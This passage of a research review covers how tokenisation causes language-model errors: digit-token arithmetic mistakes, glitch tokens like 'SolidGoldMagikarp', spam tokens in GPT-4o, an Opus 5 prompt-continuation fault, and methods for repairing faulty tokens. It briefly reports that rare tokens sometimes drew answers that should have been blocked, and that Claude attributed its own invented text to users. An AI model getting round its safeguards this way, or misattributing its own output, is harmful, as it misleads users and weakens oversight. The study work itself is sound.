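*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer sums. It gave each model 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the sum of each pair. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of the others already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

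Bie and colleagues identified two common types of error. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but an answer that starts with 567900 fits 5555550 + 123456, which is 5679006. They counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits matched such a shifted sum. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, the two types made up the following shares of each model's errors.

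| Model | Share of errors | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Anthropic and Google don't publish the tokenisers of Claude and Gemini, so Bie and colleagues inferred the digits per token from the token counts that the companies' software reports. Claude's count rises by one for every three digits, and Gemini's by one for every digit. Claude's count doesn't show whether its tokeniser groups digits from the left or the right.

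GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three, especially for long numbers. Most of its mistakes were misalignment errors, so Bie and colleagues checked whether each model's misalignment rate rose and fell in a regular cycle as the numbers got longer. They found a clear three-digit cycle for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not for the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to split numbers into single digits.

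The most common shift was also the length of one full token, which is three digits for GPT-4o and Claude and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models. The errors looked as if the model had paired each token with the neighbour of the correct one.

Cutting from the left does not directly cause the cycle. Both numbers in a problem had the same length, so the tokeniser cut them in the same places and their tokens lined up. The answer's tokens often don't line up with theirs, because about 60 per cent of such sums have an extra digit, but this happens just as often at lengths divisible by three. Bie and colleagues suggest that mixing tokens of different lengths makes misalignment worse. For example, a 61-digit number has twenty tokens of three digits and one of a single digit.

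Models that read single digits still made misalignment errors, and tended to make more of them than other models. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help. A 60-digit number has 20 three-digit tokens to line up, compared with 60 single-digit tokens. The models also differ in size, training and developer, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about whether longer or shorter tokens help. The cycle of three is stronger evidence because it appears within a single model, between sums of nearly equal length.

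### Other causes of the same errors

Some of these tasks may be hard for transformers however the text is encoded. A model writes a sum from left to right, but carrying works from right to left, so the last digit can change the first. For example, 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4444 + 5556 is 10000. Bie and colleagues note that transformers can in principle represent addition exactly. But the models they tested had evidently not learned a reliable method.

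Close carry errors fit this explanation better than a fault in the tokens. They occurred in models with both kinds of tokeniser and made up most of Claude's errors. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple formula in which a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting all *n* of them right is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model with a 2 per cent error rate at each of 15 close carries would get the whole sum right about 74 per cent of the time. The formula matched Gemma 3 27B closely. It matched several other models less well, partly because they made fewer mistakes at the last close carry.

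Models can also miscount letters after recalling a word's spelling. In an example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, a model wrote "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y", then wrote that it saw one R, and finally answered that there were two. The model had already written out the letters, so the tokens of the original word can't fully explain the mistake. This is a single response, but Hou and colleagues also note that models without a fixed tokeniser still struggle with letter tasks.

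Another possible cause is that people rarely write about the letters in words, so models have few examples to learn from. This would explain why a model can spell a word forwards but not backwards, and why it can answer the "strawberry" question but fail on a variant. How often the word itself occurs in training text seems to matter less, since Fu and colleagues reported in 2024 that it was not related to errors on letter tasks.

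Neither explanation accounts for the cycle of three. A 61-digit sum is barely harder than a 60-digit one, and there is no reason to think it is much rarer in training text. Singh and Strouse also improved results with separators while keeping the sums the same, which suggests that the tokens are the cause.

The evidence on letters is less clear. Several researchers have put separators between the letters of a word so that each gets its own token, but Uzan and Pinter report that such studies have reached different conclusions about how much tokenisation matters. They also object that separators, like other unusual splits, make the input longer and less familiar to the model. Rabe and colleagues' added spelling vectors avoid both problems, but the team tested them only in a small model, which still got most of the counts wrong.

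## Error reports from deployed systems

Researchers control which strings a model receives in a laboratory test, but not in a deployed system. When a user notices a strange answer, someone has to work out whether the tokeniser, the model or the surrounding software caused the error. The best-known case was discovered by accident during a study of something else.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were looking for prompts that would make GPT models produce a chosen word. Their method depended on related tokens having nearby embeddings, so they sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token closest to each cluster's centre. *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that the same few odd strings kept turning up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings rarely belonged to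 the cluster whose centre they were closest to.

Many of these tokens lie near the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, the 28 tokens closest to the average are all 0.0618 to 0.0642 away from it. We would expect such similar distances from random vectors that training had barely changed. In the largest GPT-2 model, however, the odd tokens tend to be as far from the average as possible. Commenters on the post pointed out that GPT-2 has tied embeddings and GPT-J doesn't, so training also moves the input vectors of GPT-2's unused tokens.

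When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat the strings, it answered "distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for "TheNitromeFan". They then asked an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, which left a few thousand candidates. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374 of them. They called 241 of these "merely confused", because ChatGPT only completed a fragment, for example by turning "ysics" into "physics". The other 133, which they called "truly weird", make up 0.26 per cent of the vocabulary, within the range that Land and Bartolo later found typical for severe under-training.

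GPT-3 often gave bizarre answers to prompts containing glitch tokens, such as a statement that it couldn't hear the user, the spelling of an unrelated word, a different glitch token or an insult like "You're a jerk." Some answers changed between attempts even at a temperature of 0, the setting at which the system should always pick the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several tokens were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors could change which one ranked highest. A commenter reported that OpenAI's probabilities also varied by about 1 per cent between calls on ordinary prompts, so changing answers alone don't indicate a glitch token.

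Commenters traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards by posting one number at a time. "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "Smartstocks" are on a list of its most active members, some of whom have posted more than 100,000 comments. The likely explanation is that these names were frequent in the tokeniser's training text, but that before training the model, OpenAI filtered out comments that contained only a number.

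A commenter suggested that because some of the usernames usually appear among numbers in the counting threads, ChatGPT read them as numbers. If that is why it answered "182", its training text must have included some of those threads, so the token was rare in that text but not absent.

*Glitch token catalog*, a later post, traced many of the remaining strings by searching the 20,610 files of OpenWebText. Long runs of "ÃÂ", a common sign of wrongly decoded text, came mostly from old comments on a single website. "EStreamFrame" didn't occur at all, and "practition" occurred in only 13 files. But ".[", which was also on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, occurred in 20,604 files, so lack of training is a poor explanation for that token.

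Several models with the same vocabulary failed on the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which is strong evidence that the token caused the errors. According to a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), Text-Davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse", while ChatGPT and Text-Davinci-003 answered "distribute". Code-Davinci-002, which the thread treats as their base model, frequently produced both words, so the later models seem to have inherited their wrong answers from it.

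Respelling provides some further evidence. One reader reported in a comment that they got a sensible answer after typing the name with a capital K, a spelling the tokeniser can't encode as the same single token. The comment doesn't identify the model, though, and OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023. Other OpenAI models continued to behave strangely after that date.

### Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

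OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new tokeniser designed to compress non-English text more efficiently. Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, soon published a list of its 100 longest Chinese tokens. In *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), Zeyi Yang reported that only three were common enough for everyday conversation. The rest were phrases from gambling or pornography, and the longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch". Experts told the magazine that OpenAI had probably not cleaned the data well enough. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions before publication.

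The tokeniser is public, so the tokens certainly exist, but the evidence that they cause errors is much weaker. Yang reported that people had used them to get completely unrelated answers from the model and, in rare cases, answers that should have been blocked. These reports don't include how many of the tokens had this effect or how often.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined the vocabularies more systematically, using a language model trained to label suspect tokens by their meaning and by search-engine results. More than 23 per cent of GPT's tokens with over two Chinese characters referred to pornography or online gambling, the highest share among the models examined.

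The paper also uses the tokens to estimate how much spam was in the training data. A low token ID suggests that BPE created the token early because the string was frequent. On open datasets, where the researchers could check the result, they found that 2 to 3 per cent of the Chinese text was polluted. They couldn't check their estimate for GPT-4o because its training data is secret. Instead, they added spam to open datasets to see whether this would reproduce GPT's tokens.

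Using these tokens as evidence about GPT-4o's training data is in tension with the idea that they are under-trained. If OpenAI trained the model on the same spam as its tokeniser, the model saw these phrases often and should have learned reasonable vectors for them. If OpenAI removed the spam before training the model, the vectors may be poor, but the vocabulary then reveals little about the model's training data. The failures that users reported fit the second possibility better, but they are too anecdotal to settle the matter.

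### GPT-5 and the weights of GPT-oss

In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called GPT-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the models' tokeniser has 201,088 tokens and extends the one used by GPT-4o and o4-mini. The release gave outsiders a way to look for suspect tokens in closed models that use nearly the same vocabulary.

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of every embedding and found about 936 unusually short ones. He concluded that these tokens probably never occurred in training and that weight decay had shrunk their vectors. This explanation assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to its embeddings, which not all developers do. The tokens are reserved special tokens and single bytes, such as F5, which never occurs in valid text. Developers would expect these to be untrained, and few users could type them.

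Finke also found that GPT-5 itself, when asked to repeat "ауааԥсыра", answered with a Malayalam word that means "people". The string appears to be an Abkhaz word for "population". If so, the wrong answer was close in meaning, which would be unlikely if the token's vector contained no information. GPT-5 may have learned roughly what the token means but not how to reproduce it. This fault is different from the one behind "distribute", and the difference would be easy to miss in a test that only records whether the model repeated the string.

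The short vectors in GPT-oss can only be used to choose which tokens to test in GPT-5, because the two models may have had different training data. GPT-5's failure to repeat the word is direct evidence about that model, but finding out whether the single token was responsible would require asking again with a space inside the word.

### Claude Opus 5 and "see the below"

In late July 2026, users found that very short prompts could make Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 5, answer questions that no one had asked. One prompt was "see the below" followed by a dash. The replies included stories, mathematical proofs, and conversations between an invented user and an assistant. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a post on LessWrong, reports that its author first thought the model was showing other people's prompts, but then concluded that it was completing the message as if it were unfinished text, as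 a base model would.

*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) dates the first reports to 27 July. Luke Nicholls, a researcher with a background in social psychology, generated several hundred replies himself. One was an accurate short biography of his late father, and many others reworked details that Claude's memory feature had saved about Nicholls.

*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports the most systematic tests. The blogger had Claude send 649 prompts through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Claude also drafted the analysis, and an OpenAI model reviewed it and rejected two of the findings. The table shows the average reply length in an early test of 72 calls without a system prompt (the hidden instructions that a developer usually places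 before a conversation).

| Prompt | Average reply in tokens |
|---|---|
| ## | 1,849 |
| Ten hyphens | 1,399 |
| Three hyphens | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
| Three equals signs | 464 |
| Three asterisks | 254 |
| An HTML tag for a horizontal line, "1.", ">" and similar | 84–223 |
| Two hyphens | 96 |
| One hyphen | 91 |
| hi | 34 |

The blogger concludes that the trigger is Markdown, a notation for formatting text in which three hyphens make a horizontal line and "##" starts a heading. The table only weakly supports this. In Markdown, ">" starts a quotation and "1." starts a list, but neither had the effect. Three equals signs on their own have no special meaning in Markdown, but the blogger counts them as a trigger. The averages are also unreliable because there were only about five calls per prompt. In another test, ten identical prompts of three hyphens produced replies of between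 17 and 4,867 tokens.

A test with longer prompts is more informative. The blogger sent three hyphens followed by "layout: post", which looks like the start of a settings block for a web page. Some replies began with "_id:", "_title:" or "_categories:", which turn the last word of the prompt into "post_id", "post_title" or "post_categories". The model had therefore processed the user's text correctly and was continuing it.

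This error is separate from the prompt boundary problem described earlier, in which a prompt that stops inside a token makes the right continuation unlikely. When the blogger sent "The quick brown fo", the model replied in all 12 attempts that the message seemed to have been cut off. The model continued broken text only when it looked like part of a document.

The instructions that came before the message also made a large difference. These are the results for three hyphens on Anthropic's own interface.

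| Setting | Replies in the form of a document |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7–10 of 12 |
| No system prompt, adaptive reasoning on | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant", reasoning off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant", adaptive reasoning on | 1 of 12 |
| A system prompt saying that a user is chatting with Claude | 0 of 24 |

*GlitchPatch* (Tang et al.) cites the Opus 5 reports as an example of glitch tokens persisting in current models. The tests make this doubtful. Hyphens and number signs are very common in web pages and code, so their tokens are unlikely to be undertrained. Several different strings had the same effect, and adding a single sentence about a conversation removed it without changing the user's tokens. More context could make a bad vector easier to correct, but a bad vector would not explain why the model continued the user's text so accurately.

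A better explanation is that Claude was completing a prompt it treated as unfinished. Three hyphens or "see the below" often introduce more text, so a model that doesn't detect the end of the user's message may write that text itself. In one run, Claude wrote a message from an invented user about making mooncakes for a grandmother, stopped mid-sentence, and then answered the message as though someone else had sent it. When users asked about such replies, Claude often attributed the text to them.

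This doesn't explain why Opus 5 lost track of whose turn it was. A serving fault may have left out the marker at the end of the user's message. The blogger rejects this kind of fault because a fixed piece of leaked text could not continue the user's exact words, but a model that never received the marker would naturally continue them. A weakness in the model's training is more likely, because a missing marker should also have affected "The quick brown fo", and the effect appeared on both Amazon's and Anthropic's services.

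Some users believed the replies contained other people's private conversations. Nicholls considers this extremely unlikely, because the invented users wrote in Claude's usual style and the replies he received contained details from his own life. A model can also learn from training what user messages look like without reproducing a particular one.

One commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reproduced the effect about 70 per cent of the time, while another failed more than 30 times in Claude's web application and then succeeded through the API. Different system prompts could explain much of the difference. The effect also occurred in the earlier Opus 4.8. Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, which may mean that Anthropic had fixed it. He found no public comment from the company, so the cause remains an inference from the model's behaviour.

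### Wrong tokens from serving faults

A model with good embeddings can still produce nonsense if the software that runs it has a bug. In February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users incoherent answers. In its incident report, OpenAI traced the fault to the step that chooses the numbers of the output tokens. The software computed incorrect results on some processor configurations, so the system picked the wrong tokens.

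Anthropic described similar faults in a September 2025 postmortem. A configuration error in August had caused some servers to give high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters could turn up in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. A separate bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular processor, sometimes made the system misidentify the most probable tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

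To a user, these serving faults can look just like the effects of a glitch token, because both produce words unrelated to the question. But a serving fault depends on which machine handles the request and when, while a glitch token keeps causing errors on any correctly working machine until someone changes the model, the tokeniser or the input text.

When errors stop and the company doesn't explain why, we can't tell whether developers fixed a server error or hid a glitch token by filtering prompts. They can do either within hours, without changing the model.

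### Tracing an error to a token

A saved conversation can show that an error occurred but not how common it is, since people mostly share the strangest answers they get. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes its linked examples as the most shocking or interesting ones, not a representative sample. Even the blogger's 1,369 calls measure how Claude responds to prompts chosen to cause trouble, mostly without the system prompt a normal application would have. Rumbelow and Watkins gave a rate for GPT-3's vocabulary because they tested every token, but their rate doesn't show how often users typed those tokens.

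Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time. The next table gives the results we would expect from a faulty token, an unfinished prompt and a serving fault.

| Check | Faulty token | Unfinished prompt | Serving fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to repeat the string, in a complete request | Usually fails | Succeeds | Fails on some attempts |
| Respell the string slightly | Error usually disappears | Error remains if the prompt still looks unfinished | No consistent effect |
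| Keep the text but split it into other tokens | Error usually disappears | Error usually remains | No consistent effect |
| Try other models with the same tokeniser | Some also fail, often with different answers | Depends on how each model was trained | Only models on the affected machines fail |
| Repeat the prompt later or on another service | Error remains | Error remains | Error often disappears |

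The easiest check is to ask the model to repeat the string, but this needs a comparison with similar ordinary strings. Asking what the string means is also useful, since a model can copy a token correctly and still misunderstand it.

Respelling works on closed models, as the "TheNitrome" example showed, but the model may handle the new spelling better for reasons unrelated to the tokeniser. Splitting the same text into different tokens avoids this problem, but the tester must be able to send token IDs directly to the model. Users of Claude can't do this, and they can't look up how it splits three hyphens because they don't have access to its tokeniser.

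If only one of two models with the same tokeniser fails, the vocabulary entry alone can't be the cause. Each comparison also needs several attempts with the same settings, because when replies vary as much as those of Opus 5, one success after a change of spelling could easily be chance.

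## Repairing tokens in a trained model

Developers who have a model's weights can test a suspect token more directly than users of a closed system. They can replace the token's vector, or encode the same text with different token IDs, and then repeat the question. If the answer is now correct, the error depended on the token.

Researchers have published four repair methods. GlitchPatch changes the token's ID, GlitchEdit changes its vector, and GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner change the computation in later layers. The first two better test whether the token caused the error, because they leave the layers unchanged.

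### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber builds on the finding by Zhang and colleagues that glitch tokens produce unusual activations. It adjusts the values, called neurons, in the MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each position separately. It first records these values for a random tenth of the normal tokens, then picks out the neurons that exceed 1 for more than 99 per cent of those tokens and the neurons that never exceed 1. When a glitch token appears, it adds β to the values in the first group and divides those in the second by α. In Llama 2 it does this in layers 19 to 28, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

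Across five models, the algorithm fixed an average of 50.06 per cent of the tokens that a model had failed to repeat, while a cruder version with α and β set by hand fixed 36.79 per cent. The algorithm calculates α and β once and uses them for every glitch token, so the correction contains no information about which token the user typed. When it works, the model must already have been able to connect the token with its text. Many of these tokens therefore had vectors that contained useful information, which fits the earlier evidence that most of the tokens on Zhang and colleagues' list had plenty of training.

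GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes a faulty token's embedding without any training. According to Tang and colleagues in *GlitchPatch*, GlitchEdit mixes the faulty embedding with those of one to ten normal tokens near it. It tries different proportions in steps of 10 per cent and accepts a new embedding only if the model then passes behavioural tests.

In a model with separate input and output tables, a new input vector affects the token only when it appears in the input. GlitchEdit fixed 59 per cent of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate tables. The prompts, IDs and layers stayed the same, so the errors it fixed depended on the input vector. This doesn't prove that poor training caused those errors, because a new vector could also compensate for a fault in a later layer.

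GlitchCleaner trains a small addition to the model. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, first remove special, undecodable and unreachable tokens from the list, and then ask the model to repeat each of the others. In Llama-2-7b-chat, 4,743 of 31,771 tokens failed. The researchers then attach an adapter to two weight matrices in the MLP of each selected layer. If *W* is one of these matrices, the model uses

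$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

Here *A* and *B* are thin matrices that share an inner dimension of only *r* = 4, so they contain few numbers, and α is a scaling factor, also set to 4. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. Training changes only *A* and *B* and uses questions about the glitch tokens paired with the correct answers. The adapter adds less than 0.1 per cent to the model's parameter count and slowed Llama 2 by about 5 per cent.

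Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88 per cent across five models. But they tested the adapter on the same tokens and the same kind of prompt used to train it, and they describe no separate test set. By a rough count, the adapter for Llama 2 has 1.2 million parameters, or about 250 per glitch token, so it could have memorised many of the answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that training works because glitch tokens are essentially untrained. But an adapter could just as well learn the right answer for a familiar token that the model misspells, so its success is weak evidence of what originally caused the errors.

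### Replacing the token's ID

GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same bytes, without changing the model's weights or layers. Simply deleting the merge rule that produces each glitch token, so that the tokeniser stops one step earlier, made the problem worse in both models that Tang and colleagues tested. When they did this for all known glitch tokens, the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary rose from 17.17 to 18.91 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 11.86 to 12.74 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B. In Llama, the deletions fixed 36.82 per cent of the glitch tokens, or about 8,100, but about 10,300 normal tokens stopped working.

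The deleted rules had also helped build longer tokens, such as "Infrastructure", which is built using "rastructure". Undoing more merges broke more normal tokens and didn't consistently repair more glitch tokens. GlitchPatch avoids breaking normal tokens by replacing only the IDs of known glitch tokens after the tokeniser has finished. It splits "rastructure" into several tokens when it appears as its own token, but leaves "Infrastructure" as one.

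The method chooses each replacement in advance. It treats the boundaries between a token's bytes as points and links two points wherever a normal token spells the bytes between them. Every route from the first point to the last is a possible replacement. With the eleven-token toy vocabulary, a faulty "hug" could become h·ug or h·u·g. The links can use any normal token, including those not used to build the faulty one. When Tang and colleagues allowed only pieces from the token's own merge history, the fix rate in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50 to 73.82 per cent.

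When a token has too many paths to test fully, GlitchPatch first ranks the paths using an estimate that takes little compute. The estimate is the sum of the failure rates of the path's tokens on three extra prompts, half the failure rate of each neighbouring pair, and a small penalty for length. GlitchPatch keeps the eight best paths, none of which may add more than eight tokens. Each must then pass three check prompts, one each for repeating, spelling and counting.

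Twelve further prompts determine the utility score. Let $m_+$ be the number that the model passes with the original ID. For a path that fixes $N_{\text{fix}}$ of the failures, breaks $N_{\text{reg}}$ of the successes and adds Δ tokens, the default score is

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

Suppose the model passes six of the twelve prompts with the original ID. One path fixes five failures but breaks one success and adds two tokens, so it scores 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.08. Another fixes three failures, breaks nothing and adds one token, so it scores about 0.25. GlitchPatch chooses the second path because the score penalises new errors heavily, even though the first passes more prompts in total (ten against nine). A path must score above 0.05 to qualify.

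GlitchPatch then tests the winning path on four confirmation prompts that it didn't use to rank or choose paths. If the path fails any of them, the token keeps its original ID. GlitchPatch doesn't try the runner-up, because if it kept working down the list, some path could pass by luck. The fix rates below come from a separate set of prompts.

Building the table of replacements took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors, depending on the model. Developers have to rebuild it whenever they change the tokeniser or the weights.

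### How many tokens the repairs fix

Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on the same ten models. The table gives average fix rates and the total number of normal tokens, out of about 1.58 million, that stopped working.

| Method | What it changes | All glitch tokens fixed | Repetition failures fixed | Normal tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 22.9% | 382 |
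| GlitchEdit | Token's vector | 58.39% | 56.1% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | Later layers, through an adapter | 70.73% | 68.3% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | Token's ID | 85.10% | 82.2% | 0 |

GlitchPatch did best on every model, with fix rates from 80.50 per cent in Gemma 4 E4B to 91.04 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B. It reduced the average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary from 14.88 to 2.27 per cent.

GlitchPatch breaks no normal tokens because a prompt without a glitch token gives the model exactly the same IDs as before. This advantage is small, since the other methods broke fewer than one normal token in 2,000. It is more useful to check whether a replacement disturbs the words around it. Tang and colleagues asked three models 1,500 questions about the other words in sentences with a repaired token. GlitchPatch corrected six wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong.

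The rival methods did much worse in this comparison than in their own papers. For Llama 3.1 8B, Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 95.09 per cent with GlitchCleaner, while Tang and colleagues got 68.07 per cent. The harder test, which adds spelling and counting and uses separate prompts, could explain part of the gap. The two versions of GlitchCleaner may also differ. Tang and colleagues suggest that it broke normal tokens because the adapter had small effects on them. In the original design, the adapter is off unless the prompt contains a glitch token, so this shouldn't happen.

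Several members of the GlitchPatch team also worked on GlitchEdit, so people with a stake in two of the four methods ran the comparison. *GlitchPatch* is a preprint from October 2026, and Tang and colleagues plan to release their code and data when it is formally published. Until then, other researchers would have to rebuild the method to check its results.

### Whether a repaired token was defective

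Smaller pieces make it easier to spell a word and count its letters, whether or not the original token was defective. A model might fail to count the letters in a well-trained token and succeed once the software splits it. But easier spelling can't explain most of GlitchPatch's success, because GlitchPatch also fixed 82.2 per cent of the tokens that a model had failed to repeat, close to its overall rate.

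Splitting everything into single characters or bytes also fixed fewer glitch tokens than this objection would predict. In the three models tested, it fixed only 48 to 54 per cent even with no limit on length, and 32 to 36 per cent with the usual limit of eight extra tokens.

Repetition has a different weakness as a test, because a new ID can make the text easier for the model to write as well as to read. Suppose a model reads a token correctly but gives it too low an output score ever to produce it. After the swap, the prompt contains the smaller pieces, which the model can copy, so the repair would succeed even though the input vector was not the problem.

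Testing how well the model predicts the text after the token avoids both problems, because the model doesn't have to spell or reproduce anything. Tang and colleagues measured the loss on the 32 tokens that follow a glitch token in a generated passage, which are the same before and after the repair. GlitchPatch lowered this loss by 3.8 per cent on average. If the loss had been 2.5 per token, the correct tokens would have become about 10 per cent more probable on average. GlitchEdit, which adds no extra tokens, lowered the loss by 1.3 per cent, so longer input can't be the whole explanation. This is good evidence that some glitch tokens give the model poor information, though the effect on predictions of the text that follows is modest.

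GlitchPatch may also find a path that happens to work if it tries enough of them. Jain and colleagues found alternative splits that let models solve programming tasks they had failed with the usual split, but this does not show that the usual tokens were defective.

GlitchPatch tests its replacements on separate prompts to catch any that pass only because they suit the prompts used to choose them. In Qwen3.8-27B, it stored a replacement for 89.2 per cent of the glitch tokens and 87.50 per cent passed the final test, so few choices failed on new prompts. But the final test covers the same three skills as the selection prompts, and it can't show whether the original token was worse than an ordinary one.

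A simpler method replaces each glitch token with the two pieces that BPE merged to form it. This repaired 38 to 44 per cent of glitch tokens in three models, compared with 85 to 89 per cent for GlitchPatch. Because the replacement is set in advance rather than chosen by a search, the lower figures are a more cautious estimate of how often the token caused the failure. They may be too low, because some of the pieces are glitch tokens themselves.

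The results by number of paths don't settle which estimate is better.

| Alternative paths in Qwen3.8-27B | Share of glitch tokens | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00% | 0% |
| 1–3 | 30.04% | 85.4% |
| 4–10 | 39.87% | 93.8% |
| 11–50 | 19.86% | 97.1% |
| More than 50 | 5.23% | 98.7% |

The 5 per cent with no alternative are mostly single bytes and other short units. Even three attempts help a lot, so a fix rate of 85.4 per cent with at most three paths does not show that choice hardly matters. If each path had an independent 42 per cent chance of working, about the rate for the fixed rule in this model, at least one of three would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

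Borderline failures could inflate even the cautious estimate. Tang and colleagues label a token as a glitch after one failed prompt, and a small change to the input could turn some of those failures into successes. Their search suggests that such tokens are common. Among Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens with an alternative path, only about 30 failed all twelve scoring prompts with their original ID. The answers to some of these prompts are easy to guess, such as whether a token's length falls within a given range. Still, the model seems to read most of the 29,451 tokens on the list unreliably, rather than not at all. The method skips the roughly 30 tokens that failed every prompt, because scoring them would require dividing by zero, and these may well include the most severely under-trained tokens.

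The evaluation of GlitchPatch lacks a control that applies the same procedure to normal tokens. Researchers could find prompts that a model fails for reasons other than glitch tokens, search for other ways to split a normal word in those prompts into tokens, and count how often the answer improves. The difference between that rate and GlitchPatch's would show how much of the repair is specific to glitch tokens.

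The three practical tasks show whether the repair helps with anything beyond the tests used to find the tokens. The results are average accuracies in five models.

| Task | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a named thing | 43.7% | 45.2% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copy a sentence | 39.5% | 41.3% | 47.0% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
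| Complete code that uses the name | 52.6% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 46.8% | 51.9% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

The questions are the most informative of the three, because the model has to recognise a name but not spell it. Accuracy rose by 25.6 points, so the model had information about many of these names that it couldn't retrieve from the original token. GlitchPatch also reduced unsafe answers to harmful requests containing glitch tokens.

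GlitchPatch fixed about 85 per cent of the tokens in the original tests, but it removed only about 41 per cent of the errors in the practical tasks. Some replacements may work only in simple prompts.

### Filtering, further training and pruning

Developers can also filter bad tokens out of the input before it reaches the model. Land and Bartolo suggest using lists of under-trained tokens for this. Filtering matters more now that models read web pages and files that no person has checked. The filter should run after the tokeniser, because the same letters can form a bad token in one place and ordinary tokens in another. It can then reject the input, delete the token or split it into smaller ones.

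Filtering suits short lists of severe cases, such as the 20 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 2 7B. A filter that rejected all 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B would block a lot of harmless text. Deleting a token also removes part of what the user wrote, so a question about "TheNitrome" would lose its subject. This matters less for control characters. For example, software for a model that never learned the carriage return can convert Windows line endings to line feeds before tokenising without changing the text's meaning.

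Training the whole model further on its bad tokens is riskier, because narrow exercises can teach it to repeat strings at the expense of its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 repetition exercises. Its score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3 to 22.9 per cent, which is no better than guessing. On the HumanEval programming tasks, its success rate on the first attempt fell from 12.9 to 0.9 per cent. When Fan and colleagues trained the same model on its glitch tokens, its MMLU score fell much less, from 46.4 to 42.3 per cent, so the damage depends on how the training is done.

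A gentler approach would be to train only the input vectors of the rare tokens, using ordinary text that contains them. In a model with separate input and output tables, this couldn't affect prompts without those tokens. For the model to learn what "SolidGoldMagikarp" refers to, some of the text must be about the user or the forum, because repetition exercises can only teach it to copy the name.

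Developers can avoid the problem by removing unused tokens before training. They can tokenise the planned training text, count how often each token occurs, and drop the rarest ones from the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo point out that under-trained tokens take up places in the vocabulary that could go to more frequent strings. Inputs would then be shorter and take less computation to process.

Merge fragments need more care, because the tokeniser still uses them to build longer tokens. It can split a fragment again whenever the fragment would appear in the final sequence, as Sennrich and colleagues proposed. GlitchPatch does much the same after training, but a model trained with this rule from the start learns to process the smaller pieces in the contexts where they will appear. Counting how often each token occurs in training won't catch every bad token, because some frequent tokens still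 fail.

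## Models trained with a different tokeniser or none

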